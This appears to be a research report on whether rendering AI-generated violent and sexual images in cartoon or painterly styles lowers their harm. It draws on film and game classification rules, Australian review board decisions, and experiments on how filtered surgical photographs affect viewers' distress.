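# Does stylization reduce the harm of AI-generated violent and sexual imagery?

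## What is stylization, and which harms could it reduce?

Image generators are AI systems that produce pictures from a written request, an existing picture, or both. Most can render the same scene as a lifelike photographic image, an oil painting, a cartoon, or a scatter of near-abstract shapes. Stylization means rendering a scene so that it visibly departs from how a camera would record it. The choice matters for violent and sexual imagery because many rules treat the less lifelike version of a scene as milder. The bodies that set age ratings for films and games take realism into account, and the companies that run image generators must decide whether to do the same in their content policies.

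Whether a stylized picture should get a milder label depends on whom it hurts and how. A cartoon of a shooting may upset a stranger less than a photograph would, but still be unbearable for the victim's family, who would recognize the face. Distinguishing such cases requires some understanding of how pictures are given a style, and more precise terms than "realistic".

### How a generator produces a style

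Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers take training pictures, add random noise to them in steps, and train a network to undo the damage. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, write the noising step as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is a compressed numerical encoding of the picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from near 1 towards 0 with each step, so the mixture gradually changes from nearly all picture to nearly all noise.

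To make a picture from text, the system starts with noise and removes it a little at a time, with the request steering every step. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that the system breaks the request into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and matches them to shapes, colors and textures that the model learned from billions of captioned images. A style word such as "watercolor" works in much the same way as "dog". OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) attributes 4o's range to training on images in a vast variety of styles. Autoregressive generators instead predict each patch of the picture from the patches before it, but a request for a style can steer them too.

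An image made this way has no tie to anything real unless the user adds one, by naming a real person or event or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on pictures of one particular subject. Someone who only asks for a cartoon of a man shot in a street gets a picture of a man who never existed. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method, needs only a small set of images.

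The other route starts from an existing picture. In March 2025, a man in Germany uploaded a photograph of his cat, Mali, to ChatGPT and asked for it in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported in *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* that the result looked like both a Ghibli character and Mali.

That double likeness is the purpose of the technique. Researchers call it style transfer, and Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Style Transfer*, describe it as splitting a picture into content, meaning the shapes of objects and their layout, and style, meaning patterns of color and texture. The neural method that Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2015 adjusts a new image until it minimizes a weighted sum:

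$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$$

The content term grows as the new image's layout departs from the original's, and the style term grows as its textures depart from those of a reference picture. Raising $b$ makes the result more painterly, but as long as $a$ is above zero, every departure from the original scene still increases the loss.

Diffusion tools retain content from the source image in other ways. *Image Generation Based on Image Style Extraction* (2025) describes methods that start from a noised copy of the original instead of pure noise. In the noising equation, they start at a step where $\alpha_t$ is still well above zero, so some of $z_0$ remains as they apply the new style. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) presents an editor that uses the written instruction, an encoding of the source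 picture's general appearance, and another encoding that retains its spatial structure.

Stylization can break the link between a picture and its source. In *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write that existing tools for stylizing faces often lose the person's identity or hardly change the style. They count both as failures, since the person should remain "unmistakably the same", and their own method lets the user set the mix of photograph and style along a continuous scale. Similarly, the scoring guide in *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) allows an edit to change style, color and texture when the instruction requires it, but gives the lowest mark if the subject becomes unrecognizable. Progress in this field therefore tends to strengthen the link to the source. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, users of that model can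 change a picture's style while keeping more of its details than before.

### Five properties behind the word "realistic"

People may mean any of five things when they call a violent or sexual picture realistic, and the case for stylization depends heavily on which one they mean.

Photorealism is the degree to which an image looks like a photograph, whether or not the event happened. It depends partly on the viewer. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) lists viewing time among the factors that affect it, along with scene complexity and visible flaws. Photorealism also has little to do with whether the content makes sense. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,643 photorealistic AI images from Instagram and Twitter and found surreal combinations in about six out of ten, including Pope Francis on a skateboard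 and an old woman beside a dragon.

Graphic detail is how much injury, blood, anatomy or sexual activity an image shows, in any style. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024), in *It matters what you see*, a review of research on news images of war and terror, use "graphic" to mean bloody. A cartoon can have much more graphic detail than a photograph of a covered body. Violence can also vary within one style, such as LEGO's plastic figures. In *Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?*, raters judged an estimated 20% of cases from the 1980 catalogs to be moderately or brutally violent, compared with 58% in 2015. These ratings measure brutality, which is not quite the same as gore.

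Perceived realism is a viewer's judgment of how true to life a depiction is. *Perceived Realism* (Cho, Shen and Wilson, 2014), a study of how stories persuade, divides it into plausibility, typicality, factuality, narrative consistency and perceptual quality. Only perceptual quality directly concerns how convincing the depiction looks or sounds. A viewer can find a drawn scene typical of real life and a glossy photograph implausible. *How to Get There When You Are There Already?*, an article on virtual reality, similarly argues that abstraction and realism are not opposites, and that a user may experience an abstract environment as realistic.

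In this report, factuality means whether an image depicts, or derives from, an event that really happened. Cho and colleagues use the word for something the viewer believes, and the viewer can be wrong about an image's origin. Researchers can ask about this belief separately from plausibility, as *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* does with one question on whether a scenario could happen in real life and another on whether it really did.

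Finally, identifiability is whether someone can recognize a real person in the image from the likeness, a name or a caption. In the sample that Peng and colleagues coded, more than a tenth of the images with visible human faces showed an identifiable politician or celebrity.

Two pictures from the White House's official X account show that these properties don't always occur together. In March 2025 the account posted a Ghibli-style image of a woman crying as an immigration officer arrested her. The Washington Post's *AI generated Ghibli images go viral as OpenAI loosens its rules* (2025) reported that the account identified her as a real person who had recently been arrested. In January 2026 the account posted what looked like an ordinary photograph of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping after her arrest. Fortune (2026) reported that the homeland security secretary's account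 had already posted the original, without the tears. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, told The Intercept (2026) that she had been "calm, rational, and dignified". Both women and both arrests were real, but only the second picture looked like a photograph, and many viewers would have had no reason to doubt the tears added to it.

Stylization can change only an image's photorealism and leave its content the same. Zang and colleagues define style transfer as changing the overall style of the entire image, and they list removing an object, replacing one and changing a pose as separate tasks. An artist or a model can turn a photograph into a drawing that includes every wound. The event in the photograph still happened, and the caption still names the victim. Perceived realism may or may not fall along with photorealism, and experiments are needed to find out.

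Cartoons often simplify blood or blur faces. In those cases, any benefit comes from showing less detail or hiding who the person is, and cropping or blurring a photograph could achieve the same without changing its style.

### Three groups a picture can harm

A harm pathway is a way an image causes harm. Stylization reliably changes only an image's photorealism, so it can reduce harm that depends on photorealism or on how real the image seems to viewers, which is partly due to its photographic look. Any reduction in other harms would be incidental.

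Age ratings are meant to protect viewers. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997), a large American analysis of broadcast and cable programs, identified three main harms from watching violence: learning aggressive attitudes and behavior, becoming desensitized to real violence, and acquiring an exaggerated fear of becoming a victim. Another harm is immediate distress. It might come from the sight of torn flesh, in which case photorealism and graphic detail both matter. It might also come from knowing that somebody died, in which case it matters whether the viewer believes the image is factual. Holman and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, arguing that people who know violence is fictional can steady themselves by attending to how well it was produced, while people looking at a real death cannot.

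Stylization could reduce learned aggression only if the learning depends on perceived realism, with viewers treating a lifelike act as a better guide to conduct than a drawn one. That is plausible, but other features matter too. The television study also looked at whether anyone punished the attacker and whether the violence had painful consequences, and a cartoonist can include or omit those as easily as a film director.

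A similar concern applies to sexual attitudes. Viewers may build what they see into their sexual scripts, their expectations of how sex goes. *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression* treats perceived realism as relevant here and defines it as how far a person thinks pornography reflects real life. Because this is a judgment about how typical the acts are, drawing a coercive act could leave its perceived realism unchanged for a viewer who already thinks such acts are normal.

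An image can damage the dignity, privacy or reputation of the person depicted, or lead people who have seen it to harass them. All of these harms depend on viewers being able to identify the person. When the harm to reputation comes from others believing something false, as with the invented tears, viewers must also take the image as evidence, so a style that prevents this should help. It does little for a woman whose colleagues pass round a sexual drawing of her, because she can be humiliated even if they know it is a drawing. Stylizing a private photograph also does not restore privacy if the result still shows what the photograph showed. In these cases, stylization would protect the person only by making them unrecognizable, which the designers of conversion tools try to avoid.

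Third parties are people who neither appear in the image nor sought it out. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe several ways in which AI-generated sexual images of children can reach them:

- Grooming, where an offender uses explicit images to manipulate a child or wear down the child's resistance. The child has to understand what the picture shows, which a clear drawing permits, so stylization would help only if children found drawn examples less persuasive.
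- Normalization, where circulation of the material makes the exploitation of children seem more acceptable. This would have to depend on perceived realism, since the subject matter is the same in any style.
- Wasted investigation, where police have to work out whether a synthetic picture shows a real child in need of rescue. This one does depend on photorealism, and an obvious cartoon made from nothing would not cause the confusion.

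Propaganda is the main third-party harm from violent images. Holman and colleagues describe how warring parties circulate pictures of atrocities, sometimes with false descriptions, to win sympathy and stir anger. A cartoon should be less persuasive than a realistic image if viewers treat the picture as proof that something happened, because it looks less factual. But if the picture works as a symbol, a cartoon may be just as persuasive and easier to share.

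### One killing in four versions

Suppose a gunman kills a man in a street and a passer-by films it. Four images might circulate: a frame of the real footage, a photorealistic picture of a similar killing with invented people, a cartoon of a similar killing generated from a text prompt alone, and the real frame converted into a cartoon.

| Version | Photorealism | Graphic detail | Perceived realism | Factuality | Identifiability |
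|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | High | As filmed | Usually high | Yes | Usually yes |
| Photorealistic, invented people | High | As requested | High if viewers take it for footage | No | No |
| Cartoon made from nothing | Low | As requested | Uncertain | No | No |
| Cartoon conversion of the footage | Low | Largely as filmed | Uncertain; higher if viewers know the source | Yes | Usually yes |

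An invented cartoon is very likely less harmful than real footage, but style is only one of three differences between them: the cartoon looks drawn, nobody died, and there is no victim to recognize. A fair test of style compares an invented photograph with an invented cartoon at the same level of gore, or real footage with a cartoon converted from it. These two tests could easily give different answers, because both versions in the second test depict a real victim who has a family. The Washington Post found conversions of this kind, Ghibli-style versions of the assassination of John F. Kennedy, circulating within days of the tool's release.

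### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that stylization reduces the harm each image does. If so, a stylized image should distress viewers less, make them less inclined to imitate what it shows, or do less harm to the person depicted than a realistic image with the same scene, gore and people. Stylization may reduce only some of these harms.

The rival hypothesis is that stylization only makes an image less likely to be detected. Platforms use image classifiers, which are models that sort images into categories such as "violent" or "sexual" so that a system can block them or a person can review them. They also use hash matching, which detects copies of known illegal or banned images by comparing digital fingerprints. A classifier trained mainly on photographs might miss a cartoon, and a stylized version of a known image might no longer match the original's fingerprint. The image would then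 be just as harmful and reach more people.

A mixture of the two is also possible, in which case total harm could rise even if each image does less. As an invented example that ignores differences between kinds of harm, suppose that a cartoon does half the damage of the equivalent photograph, but filters miss 30% of cartoons and only 10% of photographs. For the same number of attempts, three times as many cartoons as photographs would get through, and they would do 50% more harm in total. Real estimates would require measuring the harm per image and the detection rate separately, for the same scenes in different styles.

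## Why do film and game classifiers treat stylized content as milder?

Film and game classifiers were giving stylized content milder ratings long before image generators existed. Their detailed rules put into practice the idea that less lifelike pictures do less harm. But classifiers also try to avoid offending the public and to tell people what to expect, and stylization could matter for those purposes even if it did not reduce harm.

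### How the rules reward stylization

Australian classifiers rate content by its impact, meaning how strongly it affects its audience. The ratings are G for very mild impact, PG for mild, M for moderate, MA15+ for strong and R18+ for high. Classifiers refuse classification to content with very high impact, and nobody can legally sell or screen it. The Office of Film and Literature Classification's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films and Computer Games 2005* (2005) list features that may raise a scene's impact, including close-ups, slow motion, repetition and being "realistic, rather than stylised". Handsley and Biggins (2020), in *Submission to the Review of the National Classification System*, quote the same phrase from the 2012 guidelines. The distinction matters most between M and MA15+, because M is only advice, while MA15+ legally keeps out under-15s without a parent or guardian.

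The British Board of Film Classification also considers whether violence is stylized, comic, fantastical or realistic. Its lowest rating, U, allows very mild violence if the context justifies it, for example when it is comedic, animated or wholly unrealistic. At 12A, a fantasy setting can justify occasional gore. The written criteria for 15 and 18 focus on sadism, dwelling on pain, and the risk of harm, and do not mention fantasy or animation.

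PEGI, the rating system for games in most of Europe, relies more on how violence looks. According to PEGI's *What do the labels mean?*, a game rated 7 can include violence that is implied, undetailed or unrealistic. At 12, violence can be slightly more graphic if the victims are fantasy characters, but it must be unrealistic if they are human-like. Violence that looks like real life gets a 16. An 18 depends mostly on what happens, and applies to gross violence, apparently motiveless killing, or attacks on defenseless characters.

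Some researchers have adopted PEGI's line between 12 and 16. *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* counted games rated 3, 7 or 12 as non-violent, even though most games with PEGI's violence label are rated below 16. A cartoon game in which the player kills throughout could be counted as non-violent. Research that sorts games this way cannot test whether stylized violence is milder, because that assumption is built into its categories.

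In the United States, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) labels games with descriptors such as "cartoon violence", which means violence in cartoon-like situations, including attacks that leave the victim unharmed. "Fantasy violence" means violence in situations that players can easily tell apart from real life. The Motion Picture Association's film raters use similar phrases to explain their ratings. Under their rules, violence in a PG-13 film is generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent, which leaves room for extreme violence that is unrealistic. Panels of parents usually decide American game and film ratings, according to *Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?*, and those parents may have become desensitized as entertainment has grown more violent.

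All these rules mix up photorealism, plausibility and graphic detail. A photorealistic film of soldiers shooting lizard-like aliens can therefore get a milder rating without any stylization. A cartoon of a man stabbing his wife in their kitchen, however, might not be rated much milder than a live-action version. The BBFC rarely allows domestic abuse at U or PG, because it worries about how realistic violence affects children when it happens in places where they should feel safe.

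Style matters less in the criteria for sex. PEGI's ratings for sexual content depend mainly on how graphic it is, rising from 12 for innuendo to 16 for intercourse without visible genitals and 18 for explicit activity. Australia's 2005 guidelines separated R18+ films from pornography by whether the performers really had sex: "simulation, yes – the real thing, no".

### Harm, offense and consumer information

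Under Australia's National Classification Code, classifiers should protect minors from material likely to harm or disturb them, and everyone from unsolicited material they find offensive. The reasons classifiers give for leniency towards stylized content draw on both aims and on a third, helping people choose what to watch or play.

The most straightforward reason is that classifiers expect stylized content to distress viewers less. In 2021 the BBFC rated *The Suicide Squad*, a superhero film in which a humanoid shark tears people apart, 15 instead of 18. It reasoned that the anarchic comedy prevented "lingering upset" and that the special effects and imagined creatures distanced the carnage from reality. This is a claim about harm, at least for young viewers, and experiments could disprove it.

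The risk of imitation is also a concern about harm, but it gives classifiers less reason to treat stylized content as milder. The BBFC worries about violent techniques that viewers could easily copy and about glamorizing easily available weapons, such as knives. It seldom allows wrestling at U or PG, because audiences fear that young children will copy it. The risk depends mainly on the act rather than on how it is depicted. A child cannot fire an energy blast, however realistic it looks, but can copy a cartoon character who holds somebody's head under water. The BBFC faced this problem with *Wonka* (2023), in which a bumbling policeman repeatedly dunks the hero's head in a fountain. The humor helped the film get a PG, but the BBFC considered the scene too detailed for a U and noted that dunking can be dangerous.

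Classifiers also consider what audiences expect. In 2016 Australia's Classification Review Board, which hears appeals, lowered *X-Men: Apocalypse* from MA15+ to M. In the reasons that Handsley and Biggins reproduce, the board found the violence "justified by the context of a superhero battle". The board may have meant that viewers who know what is coming may be less shocked and distressed. It may also have meant that people who buy a ticket to a superhero film have consented to see superheroes fight, but their consent doesn't show how the violence affects them.

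Sometimes a mention of style is only consumer information. Australian Classification rated the 2022 animated film *Batman and Superman* M, with the advice "Animated violence". The advice tells viewers what kind of violence to expect, but the live-action *X-Men: Apocalypse* received the same rating. Similarly, the BBFC warns of "moderate fantasy violence" in *Legion Of Super-heroes* (2022), and separately of bloody images.

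Classifiers also consider public opinion. In its latest guidelines research, which involved about 12,000 people, the BBFC tested *The Suicide Squad* on participants, who agreed that the comedy, fantasy and fast action made an 18 rating unnecessary. Australian law requires classifiers to consider the standards that reasonable adults generally accept. Australian Classification's *Community standards and media content* (2019), a study of public attitudes, discusses realism of visual presentation alongside explicitness, perspective and shock. Such research can show that the public accepts a rating, but it is weak evidence on harm, because adults may not know whether a film made their children more fearful or aggressive.

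### When style fails to lower a rating

The BBFC rated Quentin Tarantino's *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* (2019) 18, higher than *The Suicide Squad*, though both films are bloody and darkly comic. In Tarantino's film, a stuntman slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face caves in. The BBFC acknowledged the outrageous humor but decided that the graphic imagery and brutality required an 18. Fantasy may explain the superhero film's lower rating, but the difference might also be due to how long Tarantino shows one victim's injuries.

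In 2011, when MA15+ was the highest rating a game could get, three members of the Australian Review Board disagreed about *Mortal Kombat*. One wanted to allow it, describing the violence as fantastical, heavily stylized, implausible and humorous, with non-human victims. The other two thought the fantasy setting did not make up for the explicit blood and gore, and the board refused classification. The guidelines list stylization and detail side by side without weighting them, so they could not settle the disagreement.

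Stylization helped more in other appeals. The Review Board lowered *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles: Out of the Shadows* from M to PG, citing fantasy, and the animated *Blinky Bill* from PG to G, citing slapstick and a "cartoony" tone. In 2013, after Australia introduced an R18+ rating for games, the board reviewed the violence in twelve games rated MA15+. It kept all twelve at that rating, describing the violence in each as unrealistic, stylized or lacking realistic detail.

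Some rules apply no matter how stylized the content is. In 2013 the board described the drug use in *Saints Row IV* as stylized and unrealistic but still refused classification, because the game rewarded players for taking drugs and the guidelines prohibited that. PEGI gives an 18 rating to any new game that simulates casino-style gambling and to any game with stereotypes likely to encourage hatred. These rules make sense if the harm does not depend on a lifelike appearance. A cartoon slot machine can teach a child to gamble, and a racist caricature can encourage hatred even though it is a drawing.

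### A real killing on a train

*Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05242 (28”)* (Classification Review Board, 2025) concerns real violence. The "film" was 28 seconds of security footage from a passenger train, connected with an investigation by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. It showed a man killing a young woman, Iryna Zarutska. The knife was blurred, but the stabbing motion, her shocked expression and the growing pool of blood were still visible. The Classification Board, which makes the original decisions, refused classification in September 2025. X Corp, whose platform carried the footage, appealed to the Review Board.

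In December a majority of the three-member Review Board gave it an R18+. They rated its impact high because the violence was real and somebody died, but not very high because the footage was brief, partly blurred and filmed from some distance away. The majority also thought it mattered that nobody had "edited or stylised" the footage "to sensationalise the violence", and noted the lack of slow motion, replays and close-ups.

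The same classification system uses the word "stylised" in two senses. In the guidelines it means unlike real life, which lowers impact, but in the train decision it means dramatized, which would have raised impact. A generated picture can be stylised in both senses, such as a comic-book panel that turns Zarutska into a drawing while zooming in on her face and exaggerating the blood.

A plain cartoon of the footage would also lose some of what persuaded the majority. They valued the film as a factual record of an event that had prompted public debate, and described the camera as a chance observer. A cartoon would be a deliberate creation and a worse record. The majority warned that they might refuse a version with no blurring, or with added editing, sound effects or commentary. The minority would have refused even the blurred footage because they thought the public did not need to see it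 to understand the killing. They also suggested that releasing security footage of people without their consent may be exploitative.

### Do these judgments match the research on harm?

Handsley and Warburton (2021), in *‘Material likely to harm or disturb them’*, collected the words that the Review Board used to describe violent content in its reasons for 29 decisions, and worked out whether each word supported a higher or lower rating. They then checked the underlying concepts against psychological research on what makes media violence more likely to influence viewers. They concluded that some of the concepts had no basis in the research and that others directly contradicted it.

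An earlier draft, which Handsley and Biggins attached to their submission, covers 23 decisions from 2011 to 2016. Realism came up most often, in 13 decisions, usually because a lack of it lowered the impact. Whether the violence was stylized came up in nine. A genre or theme, such as superheroes or fantasy, was a reason for leniency in 11 decisions, and a comic or frenetic tone was a reason in five.

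The draft argues that the board and the researchers often mean different things by realism. The board usually means that violence looks real. The draft cites long-term studies in which children were more aggressive up to 15 years later if they had identified with aggressive characters or believed that violent shows depicted life as it really is. A child could believe this about a drawn show. The draft recommends defining "realistic" as the opposite of "implausible and unlikely", so that classifiers would ask whether such violence could happen in such a situation, whatever it looked like. It adds that clearly unrealistic violence can also increase aggression, so a lack of realism should not count as proof of safety.

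The conflict between the board's approach and the research is sharper for superheroes. The board treated the genre as a reason to be lenient, but the research cited in the draft finds that violence has more influence when attractive, powerful characters commit it, when the story rewards it, and when it seems justified, which fairly describes most superhero films.

The board often treated a lack of blood or wounds as lowering the impact, and a bloodless scene probably is less upsetting. Yet the draft also cites research suggesting that viewers are more likely to learn aggression from violence that seems to cause no pain. It cites other studies in which blood in games increased hostility, so the evidence is mixed. If violence without visible harm is less upsetting but more likely to teach aggression, a cartoon in which the victim springs back up could be easier to watch and still have a worse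 effect on behavior. A single impact score cannot show this difference because it adds distress and learned aggression together.

The study is better evidence of how the board justifies its ratings than of what determines them. In the draft, Handsley and Warburton normally inferred that a word supported leniency when the board had chosen the lower of two possible ratings. But the board might have chosen the rating for other reasons and described the violence as stylized afterwards. Appeals are also unusual cases, since they reach the board only when somebody objects to the original rating. Handsley was president of the Australian Council on Children and the Media, which campaigns for ratings based on evidence of harm to children. The draft acknowledges that some scholars dispute the research on media violence.

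### Australia's proposed reforms

The Australian government has been considering a similar change. The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025) sets out 22 proposals from two research companies, the Social Research Centre and Mettlesome. One proposal would define terms and thresholds so that classifiers balance community concern against established research on actual harm. Another would have classifiers rate sexual content consistently "regardless of the artistic style or identities of those involved", except where it depicts sexual violence or non-consensual acts.

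Taken literally, the second proposal would give an animated scene and a live-action scene the same rating if they showed the same consensual acts. But its stated reason is complaints that classifiers rate same-sex scenes and fetishes more severely on moral grounds, which has little to do with animation. The companies do not say what "artistic style" covers, and they propose nothing equivalent for violence.

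In the version of the exception put to survey participants, classifiers would still rate violent or non-consensual sexual depictions strictly by their impact, with no allowance for artistic merit. If the impact test continued to treat realistic scenes as stronger than stylized ones, a drawn rape scene could still get a milder rating than a filmed one, even though drawn consensual sex could not get a milder rating than its filmed equivalent.

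The Classification Board's response (2026) supported the proposal on evidence only in principle. The board warned that relying on research into harm alone might reduce protection, including from very high impact violence, thereby acknowledging that it restricts some content without proof of harm. It also supported the proposal on sexual content, but discussed fetishes and the treatment of different communities without mentioning artistic style. The library association ALIA was more enthusiastic about basing decisions on evidence of harm rather than morality in its submission, *Update to modernise and harmonise the Classification Guidelines 2025*.

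The consultation ran from March 23 to May 18, 2026. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards*, the guidelines then in force dated from 2012 for films and 2023 for games, and the government does not appear to have replaced either since. Before the consultation, the Classification Board had removed genre themes from its list of consumer advice terms.

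### Finished works and images made on request

Much of classifiers' leniency depends on seeing the whole work, which lets them judge whether the story justifies a killing, how often violence occurs and whether the tone is comic. A single generated image may have no story and no tone beyond its style. Film trailers already pose a milder version of this problem. Handsley and Biggins complain that a trailer squeezes a film's most arresting images into 30 to 60 seconds, often disjointedly, so guidelines that rely on context and frequency are useless for judging it.

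Ratings also assume some control over who sees the work, and that control is weak even for films and games. In a survey for the Australian reforms, eight in ten children said they had watched, read or played something intended for older audiences. *Evidence that digital game players neglect age classification systems* (Hollett, Tomkinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem among players. Once posted, a generated image usually has no age limit of its own. The argument from audience expectation therefore applies to the person who requested the image, who knew what to expect, but not to a stranger who scrolls past it.

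A cartoon style may also attract a younger audience. Research for the BBFC found that British children aged 6 to 17 were disproportionately exposed to specialist sites for non-photographic pornography, and that this content often featured characters from popular animations and superhero films. A drawn image could do more total harm even if it affects each viewer less, because more of its viewers may be children.

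The number of AI-generated images alone does not necessarily rule out rating them. Of the 405,659 classification decisions made for Australian audiences in 2024–25, an automated tool for games made 394,619 and the Classification Board made 829. But the tool rates games, while an image generator's output depends on each request. For apps with widely varied user-made content, such as Facebook and YouTube, PEGI uses a general "Parental Guidance Recommended" label instead of an age rating. Such a label would warn parents about an image generator, but it would not help the developer decide which requests to refuse.

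A classifier who finds a bloody cartoon milder than live action may lower its age rating from 18 to 15, and adults can see it either way. A developer deciding whether to produce an image at all needs to know whether the harm is acceptable, which a lower age rating does not establish. The BBFC and PEGI violence criteria also do not cover whether the person shown agreed to appear, since filmmakers normally hire actors and game studios usually invent characters. But an AI user may upload a classmate's photograph without her consent and ask for a cartoon of her being beaten.

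## Do stylized pictures distress viewers less?

Ratings boards expect stylized violence to upset viewers less. In experiments that show people the same picture in different styles, participants usually find the stylized version easier to look at. But many filters remove detail as well as realism, so the loss of detail may explain part of the effect. It is less clear that people who view milder versions feel better afterwards.

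### Filtered and redrawn surgery

Surgeons sometimes use photographs of an operation to explain it, and many patients find them hard to look at. These photographs are useful for testing whether stylization reduces distress because they show real blood and flesh without cruelty. Besançon, Semmo and colleagues (2020) tried 13 automatic filters on them in *Reducing Affective Responses to Surgical Images and Videos Through Stylization*. Two filters changed only the colors, and the others smoothed the picture, emphasized its edges, or imitated media such as oil paint, watercolor and stippling. The article extends a 2018 conference paper on the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

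Four surgeons first sorted filtered versions of their own photographs by how useful they would be for explaining a procedure. They preferred filters that smooth a picture but preserve its edges, and found that watercolor, hatching and stippling removed too much information.

The researchers then showed 30 other adults five surgical and five neutral pictures. They saw each picture for two seconds at a time, once unfiltered and once through each of six filters, and rated how difficult each version was to look at, from 1 (very easy) to 9 (very difficult). Unfiltered surgical pictures averaged about 5. All six filters made them easier to look at, though Besançon and colleagues call the effects moderate. The four smoothing filters helped most, shifting the hue helped less, and grayscale helped least.

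The basic smoothing method, the bilateral filter, shows why this approach worked. It replaces the color of each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of the pixels $q$ around it:

$$I'(p) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_q e^{-\|p-q\|^2/2\sigma_d^2}\; e^{-|I(p)-I(q)|^2/2\sigma_r^2}\; I(q)$$

Here $I$ is a pixel's color, $W$ makes the weights add up to 1, and $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_r$ set how quickly the weights fall with distance and with difference in color. Inside a patch of flesh the colors are similar, so averaging removes the fine texture. At the edge of a wound the colors differ sharply, so pixels on the far side get almost no weight and the outline stays crisp. A viewer can still see what the surgeon is doing but sees less detail in the tissue. One tested filter combined a version of this method with contour lines. Eight participants said it made the photographs look like a cartoon or comic strip, and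 eight said it made them easier to look at.

Besançon and colleagues had expected color to matter more, because games and Japanese animation often recolor blood to soften violence. Their hue filter turned blood and skin blue or purple but left the texture of incisions unchanged. Four participants found the results unnatural or disturbing, and one said the patients looked like aliens.

The filters that reduced revulsion most also tended to make the content harder to recognize, and none clearly avoided this trade-off. Everyone rated both filtered and unfiltered versions, so participants could have guessed that the researchers hoped for lower ratings of the filtered ones, and Besançon and colleagues acknowledge that some may have tried to be helpful. They also tested the filters on videos, but only three surgeons judged the results, and the surgeons assessed how much information the filters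 preserved rather than how distressing the videos were.

In *EEG-Based Estimation on the Reduction of Negative Emotions for Illustrated Surgical Images*, Yang, Han and Min (2020) randomly divided 40 people into two groups, which reduced the risk of guessing. One group saw ten surgical photographs. The other saw drawings of the same ten scenes by professional scientific illustrators, whom the researchers had told to preserve as much fine detail as possible. A neural network used electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of electrical activity from each participant's scalp to estimate valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Participants also rated their own valence and arousal on 9-point scales.

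The average self-rated valence was 1.75 for the photographs and 2.85 for the illustrations. Since 5 is neutral, the illustrations were still clearly unpleasant. Average arousal was 7.15 for the photographs and 5.3 for the illustrations. Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, was 1.01 for self-rated valence and 1.37 for self-rated arousal. Values above 0.8 are usually considered large. The EEG estimates gave even larger values, 1.78 for valence and 1.82 for arousal.

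The EEG results deserve less weight than their size suggests. The researchers trained the network on a public dataset of recordings from 32 people watching music videos, not surgery. Its valence estimates, on a scale from −1 to 1, also separated the two groups perfectly. Everyone who saw photographs scored −0.73 or lower, and everyone who saw illustrations scored −0.68 or higher. With forty participants, the two groups' scores would normally overlap somewhat, as their self-ratings did. The self-ratings are also flawed, because participants gave them in a second round, from memory of how they had felt in the first.

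Yang and colleagues still provide the best evidence here that drawing a gory scene makes it less upsetting, even when the artist tries to keep the gore. But their test was imperfect because the illustrators changed the colors of blood and flesh and, according to a surgeon who reviewed their work, left out blood vessels in some places.

### Is it the style or the lost detail?

A stylized picture might distress viewers less because it looks drawn or because it shows less. The difference matters because a cartoon can still show every wound. *Emotional response and visual attention to non-photorealistic images* (Mould, Mandryk and Li, 2012) offers some evidence for both explanations. Its 42 participants viewed 18 photographs, ranging from pleasant beaches to a gun, along with versions in five artistic styles and two kinds of blur. The styles generally reduced arousal and moved valence towards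 neutral, making unpleasant pictures less unpleasant and pleasant ones less pleasant. Two painterly filters had the strongest effect, and the filters differed most on the most arousing photographs.

One filter had little effect. It simplified the photographs but kept their color gradients, the boundaries between regions and some fine detail. Participants' arousal ratings for the filtered pictures, and their valence ratings for the unpleasant ones, did not differ significantly from those for the originals. Mould and colleagues suspect that the preserved detail explains this. If so, a detailed cartoon of a killing may lose much less of its emotional force than a loose painting of the same scene.

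Lost information cannot fully explain the filters' effect on ratings. Half the participants saw the original photographs first, so they already knew what the stylized versions showed, but the filters affected their ratings just as much. Ratings of the stylized pictures also did not consistently match ratings of the blurred ones.

The researchers tracked participants' eyes to find out what else the filters did. Some filters made parts of a picture unrecognizable, and others drew attention to meaningless artifacts or made people lose interest. A cartoon from a modern image generator may have none of these faults, so it could affect viewers more strongly than a photograph altered by a 2012 filter. The photographs were also fairly mild, and the unpleasant ones included a picture of a cemetery.

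More recent work with generative models also suggests that content matters more than surface appearance. In *Regressor-Guided Generative Image Editing Balances User Emotions to Reduce Time Spent Online*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) wanted to make social media less absorbing by making its pictures less emotional. They trained a model on thousands of rated images to predict valence and arousal, and used its predictions to guide three editing methods. Two of these changed only surface features such as color and contrast. The third used a diffusion model and could also change content, for example by adding clothing or making a face look older.

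The predictive model scored the results of all three methods as less arousing. But when 48 people rated the pictures, only the diffusion edits changed their emotions as intended. Plain grayscale lowered arousal by a similar amount but made the pictures look worse. The experiment did not concern gore, and the surface edits were subtler than turning a photograph into a cartoon. But it shows that developers should not rely on an automated emotion score to judge whether a new style has made a picture milder.

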